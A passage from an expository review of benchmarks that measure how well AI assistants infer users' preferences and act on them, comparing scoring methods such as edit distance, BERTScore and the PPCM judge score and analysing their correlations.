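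Every model had higher recall than precision, so incorrect additions were a bigger problem than omissions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 64.6% of the true preferences, but only 49.1% of what it wrote was correct. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right conversations. F1 rose by about 18 to 30 points when the prompt included only the earlier sessions with the relevant preference. Kim and colleagues also read 50 low-scoring answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had usually taken a preference from the wrong context (86%), while Llama 3.1 405B had most often inferred one from the request alone (50%). A generation score can't distinguish these causes, because they can produce similarly poor answers.

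### Can the inference score stand in for the generation score?

Kim and colleagues recommend running only the inference task. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.764 between the ten models' average scores on the two tasks. The oracle results support them too. With the true preference in the prompt, nine of the ten models scored between 8.69 and 9.72, so most of the models could write a suitable answer once they knew what the user wanted. Inference is also cheap to score. The small judge, PrefMatcher-7B, has an alpha of 0.748 with the human majority, and its model averages correlate at 0.997 with GPT-4o's. (It learned from GPT-4o's marks, so it has probably picked up GPT-4o's mistakes as well.)

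But ten models are a small sample. The standard approximation (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.94 for the correlation, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when several come from the same company. The correlation also depends heavily on Mistral 7B, the weakest model on both tasks. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.63 and the interval widens to about −0.06 to 0.91, which includes zero.

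Nine of the 45 possible pairs of models change order between inference and generation, which would matter to someone choosing a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o3-mini on inference, 47.6 to 39.5, but lost on generation, 5.78 to 6.76. Their oracle scores were close (9.41 and 9.72), so differences in their ability to follow a stated preference explain little of that reversal. Some of the nine reversals may come from errors in the generation scores, which also rely on a model judge. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that such judges overrate personalized answers and agree only partly with people.

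The correlation also cannot show that a more accurate description of a preference leads to a better answer. In the generation task, the model worked from the earlier conversations, without its written inference from the first task in the prompt. The two scores therefore measure separate abilities of the same model, and a high correlation would mean only that models good at describing preferences also tend to be good at satisfying them.

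Another CUPID experiment is a harder test of the proxy. Kim and colleagues replaced the full conversations with summaries that the model had written, as a developer might well do for an assistant's memory. Mistral 7B's F1 rose by 13 points, but its generation score rose by only 0.26. Gemini 2.0 Pro's F1 fell from 49.2 to 46.4, while its generation score rose from 6.47 to 7.35. Across the ten models, the changes in the two scores had almost no correlation (about −0.15). A developer who tested only inference would have rejected summaries for Gemini 2.0 Pro, even though they improved its answers.

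A correlation between model averages also doesn't show whether a score is right for a particular user. Suppose assistant A has F1 scores of 40 and 60 for two users, and its answers score 8 and 6. For the same users, assistant B has F1 scores of 20 and 40, and its answers score 6 and 4. On average A is better on both measures, so F1 ranks the assistants correctly. But for each assistant, the user whose description has the higher F1 gets the worse answer. CUPID has both scores for every history, so researchers could test for this by calculating each model's correlation across the 756 histories.

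The inference task is therefore a reasonable way to screen out models that are far behind, and a good way to find out why inference fails. Its results are weak evidence for choosing between similar models or memory designs, or for deciding whether one person's description is good enough.

### Newer models

CUPID tested models from the 2024–25 generation, so its scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do. Newer benchmarks are harder than CUPID's oracle baseline, where the preference in the prompt always applies to the request. They test whether a model can work out which of many stored preferences apply, as a real assistant must.

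*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The correct preference was always in the prompt, along with 15 other memories. Each test paired two situations with the same request, and the preference should have guided the answer in only one of them. When the models chose from four ready-made replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, the range was 3.6% to 18.3%. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the scoring rules differ. The usual error was to follow the preference in both situations.

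In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit at a market for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts that answer as wrong, which may be a little strict, since some coffee lovers might prefer the advice. Any judge that compared "drinks only hand-poured coffee" with the true preference would give it full marks, even though the assistant's answer was wrong by the benchmark's standard.

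Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found a similar gap in smaller open models, using checklists like CUPID's with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should have ignored. But when it wrote answers, the judge scored them 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those preferences. Having the model label the preferences first cut this score to 1.83, though its score for following the preferences that did apply also fell, from 8.23 to 6.81.

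A benchmark can avoid comparing descriptions by offering a fixed set of options. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting. At each decision point the assistant must select a setting from a short list, so exact match is enough to score the choice. A separate score covers what the assistant then does. Li and colleagues found it hard to get the models to override their default habits, even when the correct preference was available.

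## Scoring what the assistant does with the preference

An action-quality score works the same way however the assistant worded the preference, even if it wrote nothing down. To get the score, researchers usually either count the changes a user makes to the assistant's output or have a model judge check the output against the true preference.

### Edit distance

PRELUDE penalizes the assistant by edit distance, which counts token insertions, deletions and substitutions. For example, a user might change "The town was founded in 1502" in the draft to "Founding: 1502". If each word, the number and the colon count as one token each, the user keeps "1502", replaces two of the other five tokens and deletes three, so the edit distance is 5.

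Gao and colleagues also report a length-normalised form:

normalised distance = d(y, y′) / max(|y|, |y′|)

Here d is the edit distance between the draft y and the user's version y′, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. The distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so the result lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 5/6, or 0.83. Gao and colleagues added this form because the edit distance in a single round has no upper limit, and a few very long rewrites could dominate the total. The raw distance is still better if the aim is to save the user time, since a long email takes longer to rewrite than a short one.

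Edit distance suits a writing assistant because a good draft saves the user editing. Users produce the data as they work, and the score can be computed without knowing f*. But it measures effort only roughly. Deleting a 100-token paragraph takes a second and adds 100 to the distance, while correcting one wrong figure adds about 1, no matter how long the user spent looking it up.

### Two haikus and a plain sentence

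In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues show how badly edit distance can go wrong. They had GPT-4o summarise an encyclopedia article on hot dogs three times, twice with the preference "use a haiku" and once with "use a single short sentence". One haiku begins "A sausage in bun" and the other "Grilled or steamed sausage". The sentence defines a hot dog and lists some toppings. The last column of the table gives a model judge's rating, from −2 to +2, of how well each text follows "use a haiku".

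| Pair | Edit distance | Normalised | BERTScore | Judge's ratings (PPCM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First haiku, second haiku | 17 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 2 and 2 |
| First haiku, sentence | 16 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 2 and −2 |
| Second haiku, sentence | 17 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 2 and −2 |

The first haiku is closer to the plain sentence than to the second haiku by edit distance, and normalising by length widens the gap. BERTScore rates the two haikus as the most similar pair, but the first haiku's similarity to the second is only 0.07 higher than its similarity to the sentence. The judge's ratings completely separate the haikus from the sentence.

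Two texts written independently rarely share many tokens in the same order, so their edit distance is close to the maximum whatever else they have in common. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using edit distance to compare independent texts than against its use in PRELUDE, where the user starts from the draft and keeps whatever is suitable. The example also consists of only three short texts, which the researchers picked to make a point.

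The reruns of PRELUDE in the same paper, with five repetitions of each method, give a better idea of the noise in practice. Relative to the gap between the no-preference and oracle baselines, edit distance varied no more than the judge's ratings on summaries, but it was usually noisier on emails. For the no-preference assistant on emails, the standard deviation of edit distance was 10.2 tokens, more than a third of the 28.8-token gap between the baselines. The standard deviation of the judge's ratings was about a seventh of the corresponding gap in ratings.

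### When the user edits the assistant's draft

In PRELUDE, a draft that follows two thirds of f* and one that follows all of it may both pass the simulated user's yes-or-no check, which gives both an edit cost of zero. Once drafts pass, a better description of the preference doesn't improve the score. CIPHER may not even produce a better description, because it keeps its current one after a round with few edits.

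The PRELUDE reruns suggest that this happens often. On summaries, PREDICT closed 93% of the gap between the baselines when measured by edit distance, but 78% when measured by the judge's ratings. On emails, the three learning methods closed 30% to 59% of the gap by edit distance and only 6% to 11% by the judge's ratings. We would expect this difference if many drafts passed the check while following only part of f*. But the email percentages are uncertain because the two baselines were only 0.62 apart on the judge's four-point range.

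Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. If people leave an adequate draft alone, then an editing cost of zero is accurate, and a developer who wants to save them work has measured the right thing. But a researcher who wants to know how much of the preference the assistant understood can't learn much from drafts that users leave unedited.

The draft also influences what the user writes. In an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, again about hot dogs, the assistant has inferred "question answering style" for a user whose true preference is "style targeted to young children", so it drafts four questions with answers. The simulated user simplified the language and called the hot dog a "yummy snack", but kept the question-and-answer format. When the simulated user summarised the article without seeing a draft, it wrote two ordinary paragraphs with no questions.

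The assistant therefore received only a small penalty for guessing the format wrong. The edited version is also misleading evidence for the next round, because it still contains the questions, which look like something the user wants. Real people may well leave the format unchanged too, since reformatting a text is more work than changing some words. Their edits would then accurately reflect how much effort they made, but would be a poor guide to what they would have written themselves.

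PLUME removes the editing step. The simulated user and the assistant each write their own version from the same article or notes, and the assistant learns by comparing the two. This deals with both problems, but the score no longer reflects anyone's editing effort. Edit distance also works worst on pairs of texts written independently, so PLUME's main action-quality score compares the assistant's draft with the true preference instead of with another text.

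### PPCM

This score is the per preference-component match, or PPCM:

PPCM = (1/n) Σᵢ judge(f*ᵢ, y)

Here n is the number of components in the true preference, f*ᵢ is one of them, and y is the assistant's draft. The judge is GPT-4o, prompted to act as an experienced editor evaluating writing samples. Each prompt contains the draft and one component. GPT-4o must first discuss specific excerpts, then choose one of five verdicts on whether the draft exhibits that component: clearly exhibits (+2), somewhat exhibits (+1), neither exhibits nor contradicts (0), somewhat contradicts (−1) or clearly contradicts (−2).

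One of PLUME's email users has the four components in this table. The draft and the ratings are invented.

| Component | The draft | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| be highly inquisitive | asks five questions | +2 |
| include several long and flowing sentences | has one | +1 |
| use emojis | has three | +2 |
| write using conditional expressions | states everything as plain fact | −2 |

PPCM is (2 + 1 + 2 − 2)/4 = 0.75. A draft rated +1, +1, +1 and 0 would get the same score, although it follows three components weakly, while this one follows three and fails the fourth outright. PPCM weights all components equally, even if the user cares about one far more than the rest.

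The score GPT-4o gives also depends on whether it treats a missing feature as a contradiction. An email without emojis could get −2 for "use emojis" if it does, or 0 if it doesn't. PLUME's no-preference assistant averages −1.00, so GPT-4o seems to count many omissions as contradictions.

PPCM doesn't penalise a draft for differing from another good draft, so both haikus get +2. The separate ratings also show which component went wrong. However, PPCM requires a written f*, which exists only in a benchmark, and researchers have to trust that the judge rates a text much as a person would.

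### Unwanted extras

PPCM covers only the components of the true preference, so it measures recall but not precision. Suppose the inferred preference also included "end with a limerick", and the email above ended with one. None of the four prompts covers limericks, so the score would probably still be 0.75. An unwanted component lowers PPCM only if it interferes with a wanted one, as a formal tone might interfere with modern slang.

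PROSE splits its description into components, checks each one against the user's earlier texts, and prunes those that the texts don't support. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran the method with and without pruning. Pruning improved Preference Similarity by 1.5% and PPCM by 1.7% on the scale between the baselines. In raw terms, PPCM rose from 1.02 to 1.07, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, so the gain could easily be chance. Yet with the model Qwen2.5-72B, pruning cut the average description for summaries from 937 characters to 628, while PPCM went from 0.97 to 0.99.

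The pruned components may have been harmless. "Be concise and direct" describes what the model does anyway, and the model can ignore "include personal details about characters" when an article has no characters. Or the components may have changed the drafts in ways that PPCM doesn't measure. After reading the logs, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they acknowledge that their metrics have difficulty detecting irrelevant preferences. Having the judge look for components that appear in f but not in f* would help show which explanation is right.

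The paper's grid game is a partial check, because an agent loses a point for each disliked colour or shape it collects. Pruning raised the average reward from 1.25 to 1.40, a gain of 7.0 points on the scale between the baselines. The PPCM gains from pruning were smaller, at 1.6 points for summaries and 5.2 for emails. One would expect this difference if PPCM misses some of the harm, but the evidence is weak because the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

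PPCM also doesn't measure damage to the rest of the text. The judge's prompt doesn't include the original article, so an invented or missing fact may not lower the score. An answer that drops an important warning could still earn +2 for "be brief". *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often answers leave out information that the user needs for a decision. For Gemini, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.64 when a preference was stored in its memory. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark of personalised reasoning, guards against part of this problem by scoring an answer's accuracy separately from its fit to the user's preferences.

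Users do not always prefer personalised answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people made about 1,000 comparisons between answers to their own questions. They did not consistently prefer the answers that drew on their memories, and sometimes strongly preferred the ones that didn't.

### Placing a score between the baselines

A PPCM of 1.07 is easier to interpret on the percentage scale between the no-preference and oracle baselines. In the PROSE experiments, these averaged −1.00 and 1.83 across both tasks and four models. PROSE itself averaged 1.07, and the better version of CIPHER averaged 0.14:

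PROSE: (1.07 − (−1.00)) / (1.83 − (−1.00)) = 2.07 / 2.83 = 73%

CIPHER: (0.14 − (−1.00)) / (1.83 − (−1.00)) = 1.14 / 2.83 = 40%

When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that PROSE improves on CIPHER by 33%, they mean this difference of 33 percentage points.

The same scale can include assistants that never write a description. One comparison method puts the user's earlier texts in the prompt. It would rank last on Preference Similarity alone, with a score of zero, because it has no description to compare. But its PPCM of 1.37 places it at 84%, above PROSE and second only to using the earlier texts and PROSE's description together, which gives 88%.

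The scale also works for edit distance. In the original PRELUDE experiments, the total edit distance for summaries was 48,269 tokens without a preference, 6,573 with the oracle and 32,974 with the best version of CIPHER. CIPHER therefore closed 37% of the gap, and on emails its best version closed 78%. Another method learned one description from the first five rounds and used it for every later document. Its total edit distance on summaries was 65,218 tokens, a score of −41%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the description pushed the model towards a single style, which led to extra edits whenever that style was wrong.

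A percentage also doesn't show how far apart the baselines are. In *PREDICT*, the PPCM gap between them for emails was 0.62 in PRELUDE and 2.91 in PLUME, so a change of 0.1 equals 16 percentage points in PRELUDE and 3 in PLUME. The gap in PRELUDE is narrow partly because some of its preference components, such as "clear", describe how the model writes by default. Random variation that would barely change the percentage in PLUME can therefore look like a real improvement in PRELUDE.

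### Wrong inference or failure to follow

A low score doesn't show why the output was bad. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) describe a user whose request to polish an email reveals a peanut allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish recommendation.

| | Recommends a safe dish | Recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant inferred the allergy | success | failure to follow |
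| Assistant did not infer the allergy | luck | wrong inference |

An oracle run can separate the two kinds of failure. The researcher puts "This user has a peanut allergy" in the prompt and repeats the request. If the assistant now recommends a safe dish, the inferred description probably caused the failure. If it still recommends peanuts, better inference wouldn't have helped. Outputs vary between runs, so the request is worth repeating several times.

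The same logic applies to averages. PROSE's PPCM of 1.07 is 0.93 below the maximum of 2. The oracle is 0.17 below the maximum, which is roughly the part of PROSE's gap that comes from failing to follow a correct preference. The other 0.76 comes from inference. Individual models show the same pattern. On emails, the small model Qwen2.5-7B followed the true preference almost as well as GPT-4o, scoring 1.95 to GPT-4o's 1.97, but it was much worse at inferring preferences. With preferences inferred by PROSE, it scored 0.78 and GPT-4o scored 1.55.

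This division is only approximate, because the true preferences are about 120 characters long while PROSE's descriptions are several hundred. A model that reliably follows a short list may overlook items in a long one, and the calculation would wrongly count those mistakes as inference errors.

### Knowing a preference without applying it

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 show that assistants often fail to use an available preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested whether ten models followed a preference that a user had stated or implied early in a conversation. In default settings, accuracy fell below 10% once the conversation passed ten turns. Reminding the models helped, which suggests that they hadn't entirely lost the information, though behaviour alone can't confirm this.

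Feng and colleagues therefore gave each of 1,000 preferences two tests. The Know test asks about the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test sets a task where the preference matters but doesn't mention it, such as planning a spring picnic. GPT-5 judges whether the answer takes more account of the preference than an answer written without any memory of the user. The utilisation rate is the share of known preferences that the assistant also acts on:

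utilisation rate = N(passes both) / (N(passes both) + N(passes Know, fails Act))

When users had stated their preferences, GPT-4o passed 99.0% of the Know tests but only 37.7% of the Act tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash passed 99.5% of the Know tests and 71.9% of the Act tests. Across all conditions, the best of the 16 systems acted on about two thirds of the preferences it knew. Preferences about health and therapy had the lowest utilisation rates.

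Some results also fall in the "luck" cell of the table. When a preference was only a side detail of another request, the memory system Zep passed 2.3% of the Know tests and 10.8% of the Act tests. It therefore passed the Act test without being able to state the preference in at least 8.5% of cases. When this many good outputs have other causes, a good output is weak evidence that the system inferred the preference correctly.

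It would be natural to read the gap between Know and Act as a failure to follow. Feng and colleagues checked this with oracle runs on Mem0, a memory system that stores short facts extracted from conversations. They took all 722 cases in which the assistant passed the Know test but failed the Act test, and repeated the Act test with more help:

- With the original conversation in the prompt, 30.7% of the cases passed. Mem0 had failed to retrieve the relevant conversation for the task.
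- With the preference itself in the prompt, another 53.0% passed. The assistant could not extract the preference from the conversation while working on something else.
- The remaining 16.2% failed even then.

Strictly speaking, only the last group are failures to follow the preference. An assistant that can answer a question about an allergy may still not have the allergy in its prompt, in usable form, when it suggests dinner. These runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the proportions may differ for current models.

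Li and colleagues score an assistant's choice of setting separately from its behaviour, which a judge rates from 1 to 5. In oracle runs, they gave newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, the true preference, and the models almost always chose the right setting. For 25 of the 30 settings, the behaviour was rated at least 4 in 95% of the cases where the model had chosen correctly. For the other five, the figure was 60%. Compared with having no memory, the oracle raised correct choices on these five settings from 33% to 96%, but raised the share of replies rated at least 4 only from 24% to 59%.

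The five settings all go against what models tend to do. They include giving terse answers, offering few alternatives, hiding the reasoning and asking for missing facts instead of guessing. In one case, the model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section with three reasons for the date it had picked. Results were better in CUPID's oracle runs, where most models scored near the top. Failure to follow is evidently a much larger problem for some preferences than for others, and an average over a whole benchmark can hide this.

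Coding agents have a similar problem. *TellOnce* (2026) introduces the term "access–compliance gap" for cases where an agent stores a user's correction and retrieves it into the prompt, but still produces work that violates it. The benchmark checks the agent's final response or the state of its files, so an agent gets no credit for just repeating the rule.

An oracle run isolates failures to follow a preference only if the prompt contains no preferences other than the one that applies. *AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, compares two versions of an agent. One gets the user's complete true profile and has to find the relevant preference in it, while the other gets only the preference that the task requires. If the first version fails and the second succeeds, the agent can follow the preference but didn't recognise that it applied.

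Models also often make the opposite error and use a preference where it doesn't apply. Lu and colleagues had eight models write their own answers to pairs of situations in which the preference suited only one. The models used it in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. The range was almost the same for pairs in which the model had already picked the right ready-made reply in both situations. PPCM would score such answers highly, because an answer that follows a true preference in the wrong situation still clearly shows that preference. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by having their judge decide separately whether an answer uses the preference and whether it suits the situation.

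## Do the two kinds of score agree?

If better descriptions reliably led to better writing, a developer could grade whichever was easier. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this in *PREDICT* by giving an assistant descriptions of varying completeness, then scoring both the descriptions and the resulting texts. They repeated the experiment with more scoring methods in their 2025 paper.

### Every subset of a true preference

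The experiment starts with a true preference, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and uses every subset of its components. A preference with n components has 2ⁿ subsets, so this one has eight, from the empty set to the full set. For each subset, a separate copy of the assistant completes five tasks with that subset as its description of the preference. The copy with "bullet points, brief" has a better description than the copy with only "brief", so its summaries should be better too.

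For each pairing of a description score with an output score, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues then computed the Pearson correlation:

ρ = Cov(P, G) / (σ_P σ_G)

Here P is the score for the description and G is the score for the output. Cov(P, G) measures how much the two rise and fall together, and σ_P and σ_G are their standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means a falling line, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. A lower edit distance is better, so edit distance agrees with a description score when their correlation is negative.

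PRELUDE's two scores, preference accuracy and edit distance, had a correlation of −0.35 in 2024 and −0.43 in 2025. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship between the scores accounts for 12% and 18% of the variation in either one. On emails alone, the 2024 correlation was 0.05, so the two scores were essentially unrelated.

This design also gives more weight to preferences with more components. The six components for news articles produce 64 subsets and the three for Wikipedia articles produce eight, so if every subset counts equally, news articles count eight times as much.

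### PLUME

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues blame the weak correlation partly on the scores and the editing step, and partly on PRELUDE's preferences, some of which, such as "clear", barely change the output. PLUME keeps PRELUDE's articles and notes but replaces the preferences, following four rules:

- Every preference has the same number of components (four).
- Preferences for the same task share a structure. Every user who wants summaries has a preferred layout, such as "step-by-step", and a preferred genre, such as a children's book.
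- Components should neither overlap nor conflict, as far as possible. "Use archaic language" would overlap with "write in the style of old-timey radio", and "use emojis" would conflict with "use a formal tone".
- No component describes what the model does by default, so a draft written without the preference should score lower.

The resulting users have rather unusual preferences. One wants encyclopedia articles summarised as a rhyming screenplay with modern slang and many semicolons. The third rule is also hard to follow. Another user, for example, wants headers and sub-headers in the style of a tweet.

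These preferences affect the output more. In *PREDICT*, they widened the PPCM gap between the baselines from 2.45 to 3.17 on summaries and from 0.62 to 2.91 on emails. In the 2025 runs, which averaged four models, PLUME's gaps were 2.80 and 2.86. A narrow gap weakens a correlation because random differences between drafts can hide the effect of adding or removing a component.

Researchers still use PLUME's preferences. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests whether changing a model's internal activity instead of its prompt can make it follow them.

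### The correlations

The table gives the correlations across both tasks that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reported in 2025. Preference Similarity is the five-point grade from GPT-4o, and description length is the number of characters.

| Score for the description | PRELUDE, edit distance | PRELUDE, PPCM | PLUME, edit distance | PLUME, PPCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | −0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
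| BERTScore | −0.43 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.68 |
| Preference Similarity | −0.39 | 0.42 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| Description length | −0.31 | 0.37 | −0.21 | 0.71 |

Edit distance barely agrees with the description scores on PLUME, where the user and the assistant write separate texts. PPCM agrees with them much more closely, except for preference accuracy.

PLUME uses different preferences from PRELUDE and has no editing. A third set of runs helps to separate the effects of these two changes by keeping PRELUDE's preferences but having the simulated user write a text from scratch. Without editing, the correlation between preference accuracy and edit distance weakened from −0.43 to −0.09, while the correlation between Preference Similarity and PPCM barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.46. The second correlation rose to 0.73 with PLUME's preferences, so most of its improvement came from the choice of preferences.

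The correlation of 0.73 may not hold for other users. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wanted a benchmark in which the two kinds of score correlate, and chose preferences that visibly change the output. Real users often want things like "clear" and "brief", which are closer to PRELUDE's preferences, so for them the correlation may be nearer to PRELUDE's 0.42.

The figures also don't show that a model judge is better than BERTScore. BERTScore's correlation with PPCM on PLUME was 0.76 in *PREDICT* and 0.68 in the 2025 paper. That difference of 0.08 between two versions of the same experiment is larger than the judge's lead of 0.05. The 2025 paper states that Preference Similarity and PPCM had the highest correlation in every situation, but in its full results BERTScore does better on PRELUDE and ties at 0.79 on PLUME's emails.

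### What the subsets leave out

Every description in this experiment consists of phrases copied from the true preference. A description may omit phrases, but it never rewords, reverses or invents them. The experiment therefore varies only how complete a description is.

Completeness alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose a PLUME draft gets +2 for each component in its description and −1 for each one left out. If the description contains k of the four components, then

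PPCM = (2k − (4 − k)) / 4 = 3k/4 − 1

Any description score that rises steadily with k would correlate perfectly with this, whether or not it measured meaning. Real drafts are less regular, but the result for description length suggests that something similar happened. Length does not measure meaning, yet it correlated with PPCM at 0.71, slightly better than BERTScore and almost as well as the judge, because longer descriptions contain more of the right phrases.

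Outside the experiment, the length of a preference description predicts PPCM poorly. When GPT-4o wrote summaries for PLUME, the true preferences averaged 121 characters and led to a PPCM of 1.69, while PROSE's descriptions averaged 447 characters and led to a PPCM of 1.15.

This test is also easy for BERTScore. Nearly every word in a subset also appears in the true preference, so precision stays close to 1 and the score mostly reflects how much is missing. The experiment can't show whether BERTScore would still correlate with PPCM if half the descriptions were paraphrases, or if some included "use no emojis".

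Using GPT-4o to play the user and to grade both Preference Similarity and PPCM may also inflate the judge's correlation. If GPT-4o interprets "write using conditional expressions" in an unusual way, that could affect both grades and make them agree more than grades from two independent judges would.

The low correlations are more informative than the high ones. A pair of scores that correlates poorly on correctly worded descriptions is unlikely to do better on an inference method's own wording. This counts against using preference accuracy with edit distance, especially on PLUME. The high correlations don't show that a description score can handle rewording.

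### Comparing whole methods

Wording does vary when researchers compare complete inference methods, because each method writes its own descriptions. PLUME's emails provide the most striking reversal. CIPHER-1, the version of CIPHER that retrieves one past document, scored higher than PROSE on Preference Similarity, 1.67 to 1.47, but far lower on PPCM, 0.33 to 1.24. These are averages over four models:

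| Model | Similarity, CIPHER-1 | Similarity, PROSE | PPCM, CIPHER-1 | PPCM, PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.32 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.82 | 1.55 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.79 | 1.60 | 0.37 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 1.75 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 1.55 |

Every standard error in the table is 0.10 or less. PROSE's lead on PPCM is at least seven standard errors for every model, so it is not chance. The similarity results are less certain. CIPHER-1 leads by two to three standard errors for the first three models, which is only suggestive with five runs each. With GPT-4o, PROSE leads on both scores, but its lead on similarity is within the noise. The reversal may therefore not hold for stronger models, but even with GPT-4o the similarity grades barely differ when the emails differ greatly.

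Part of the reversal may come from how the two scores treat items in a description that the true preference doesn't contain. On emails, CIPHER-1's descriptions averaged 52 to 149 characters, while PROSE's averaged 532 to 881. A judge comparing descriptions might mark the long ones down for such extra items, whereas PPCM is mostly unaffected by them. PROSE's emails might then be worse than their PPCM scores indicate.

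A small study supports PPCM's ranking. Sixteen participants compared texts from CIPHER with texts from an assistant that had both PROSE's description and the user's earlier writing in its prompt. They preferred the second assistant's texts 91.8% of the time. Across both tasks, this assistant averaged 1.37 on Preference Similarity, slightly below CIPHER's two versions (1.44 and 1.46). On PPCM, it averaged 1.49, compared with 0.14 and 0.09 for CIPHER. Because the second assistant could also imitate the user's earlier texts directly, the study doesn't show how much PROSE's description contributed.

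PRELUDE's summaries provide only weak evidence of another reversal. In *PREDICT*, CIPHER-1 had a higher preference accuracy than PREDICT (0.79 against 0.73) but a worse average edit distance (49 against 9). The standard deviations of the accuracies were 0.07 and 0.10 over five runs, so the difference in accuracy is within the noise. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2025, CIPHER-1 scored lower than PROSE (0.61 against 0.68).

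The gap in edit distance is much more reliable. The distances had standard deviations of 9 and 5 in *PREDICT*, and in the 2025 rerun they were again 48 for CIPHER-1 and 9 for PROSE. Preference accuracy did not reflect this fivefold difference in editing. BERTScore did worse in that rerun, since it was higher for CIPHER-1's descriptions (0.13) than for PROSE's (0.01), with standard errors of 0.03.

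BERTScore can also miss a large improvement. This table adds CIPHER-1 to the earlier comparison between PREDICT's compound phrases and short components, again on PLUME's summaries:

| Method | BERTScore | PPCM |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER-1 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| PREDICT with compound phrases | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| PREDICT with short components | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Moving from CIPHER-1 to compound phrases raised BERTScore by only 0.03 but PPCM by 1.39. Splitting the phrases raised BERTScore by four times as much but did not raise PPCM.

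On average, the assistant that had the user's earlier texts in its prompt but no description scored 1.37 on PPCM, while PROSE scored 1.07. Both figures have a standard error of 0.05, so the average gap is real, but it disappears with GPT-4o, where the assistant with the earlier texts scored 1.32 and PROSE scored 1.35.

These examples could be exceptions, so it helps to look at all the methods that put only a description in the prompt. There are nine in *PREDICT*, including two versions of CIPHER, and eight in the 2025 paper, again including two of CIPHER. Correlating their published PLUME averages gives:

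| Description score, correlated with PPCM | All methods | Without CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, summaries (2024) | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore, emails (2024) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Preference Similarity, summaries (2025) | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Preference Similarity, emails (2025) | −0.71 | 0.34 |

None of these figures is precise, because there are so few methods and most are close variants of each other. Still, the same judge applied to the same eight methods gives a strong positive correlation on summaries and a strong negative one on emails. Removing two methods also greatly changes three of the four figures. A description score that ranked one group of methods correctly may therefore not do so for another group or task.

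The grid game has a fixed vocabulary, so differences in wording don't affect the comparison. Six versions of PREDICT had set overlaps between 0.41 and 0.49, and the version with the highest overlap also collected the most reward, 1.40. The other five rewards were between 1.18 and 1.25, with standard deviations of 0.15 or more, so their order means little. Even here, reward isn't proportional to overlap, since an overlap of 0.49 closed 69% of the gap in reward between the baselines.

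### Evidence from other benchmarks

A flawed output score can also cause weak agreement. In the study by Gröner and Chiou, 30 people rated how well each summary suited an assigned audience, then edited it. Their ratings correlated with edit distance at only −0.32. Some participants cut sentences but rephrased almost nothing, possibly because they were tired. If edit distance is this loosely related to what users think of a draft, we shouldn't expect even an excellent description score to correlate strongly with edit distance.

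Description scores don't always agree with each other either. *Textual User Taste* (2026) uses seven scores to evaluate written profiles of people's musical tastes. Two underlying factors, richness of content and factual quality, account for 93.7% of the variation in those scores. The factuality and relevance scores have a correlation of −0.18. Different description scores could therefore rank the same profiles quite differently, and at most one of those rankings can match the ranking by recommendation quality.

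Two other studies found closer agreement. In *StreamProfileBench* (2026), language models build profiles of people from their social media posts. Ranking three models by human judges' grades of their profiles gave the same order as ranking them by how many of each user's interests they predicted. But the three models were chosen to represent strong, moderate and weak performance, so most reasonable scores would put them in that order, and even a random ranking would do so one time in six.

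*PREFINE* (2025) infers what a reader likes in a story, writes this down as a grading rubric, and uses the rubric to revise a draft. Fourteen users rated how well their rubric fitted them and scored the stories. Those who thought the rubric fitted them better tended to score the stories higher. This is encouraging because the users judged the rubrics themselves, without a reference text. However, as the paper acknowledges, some participants may give high ratings to everything, which would produce the same pattern.

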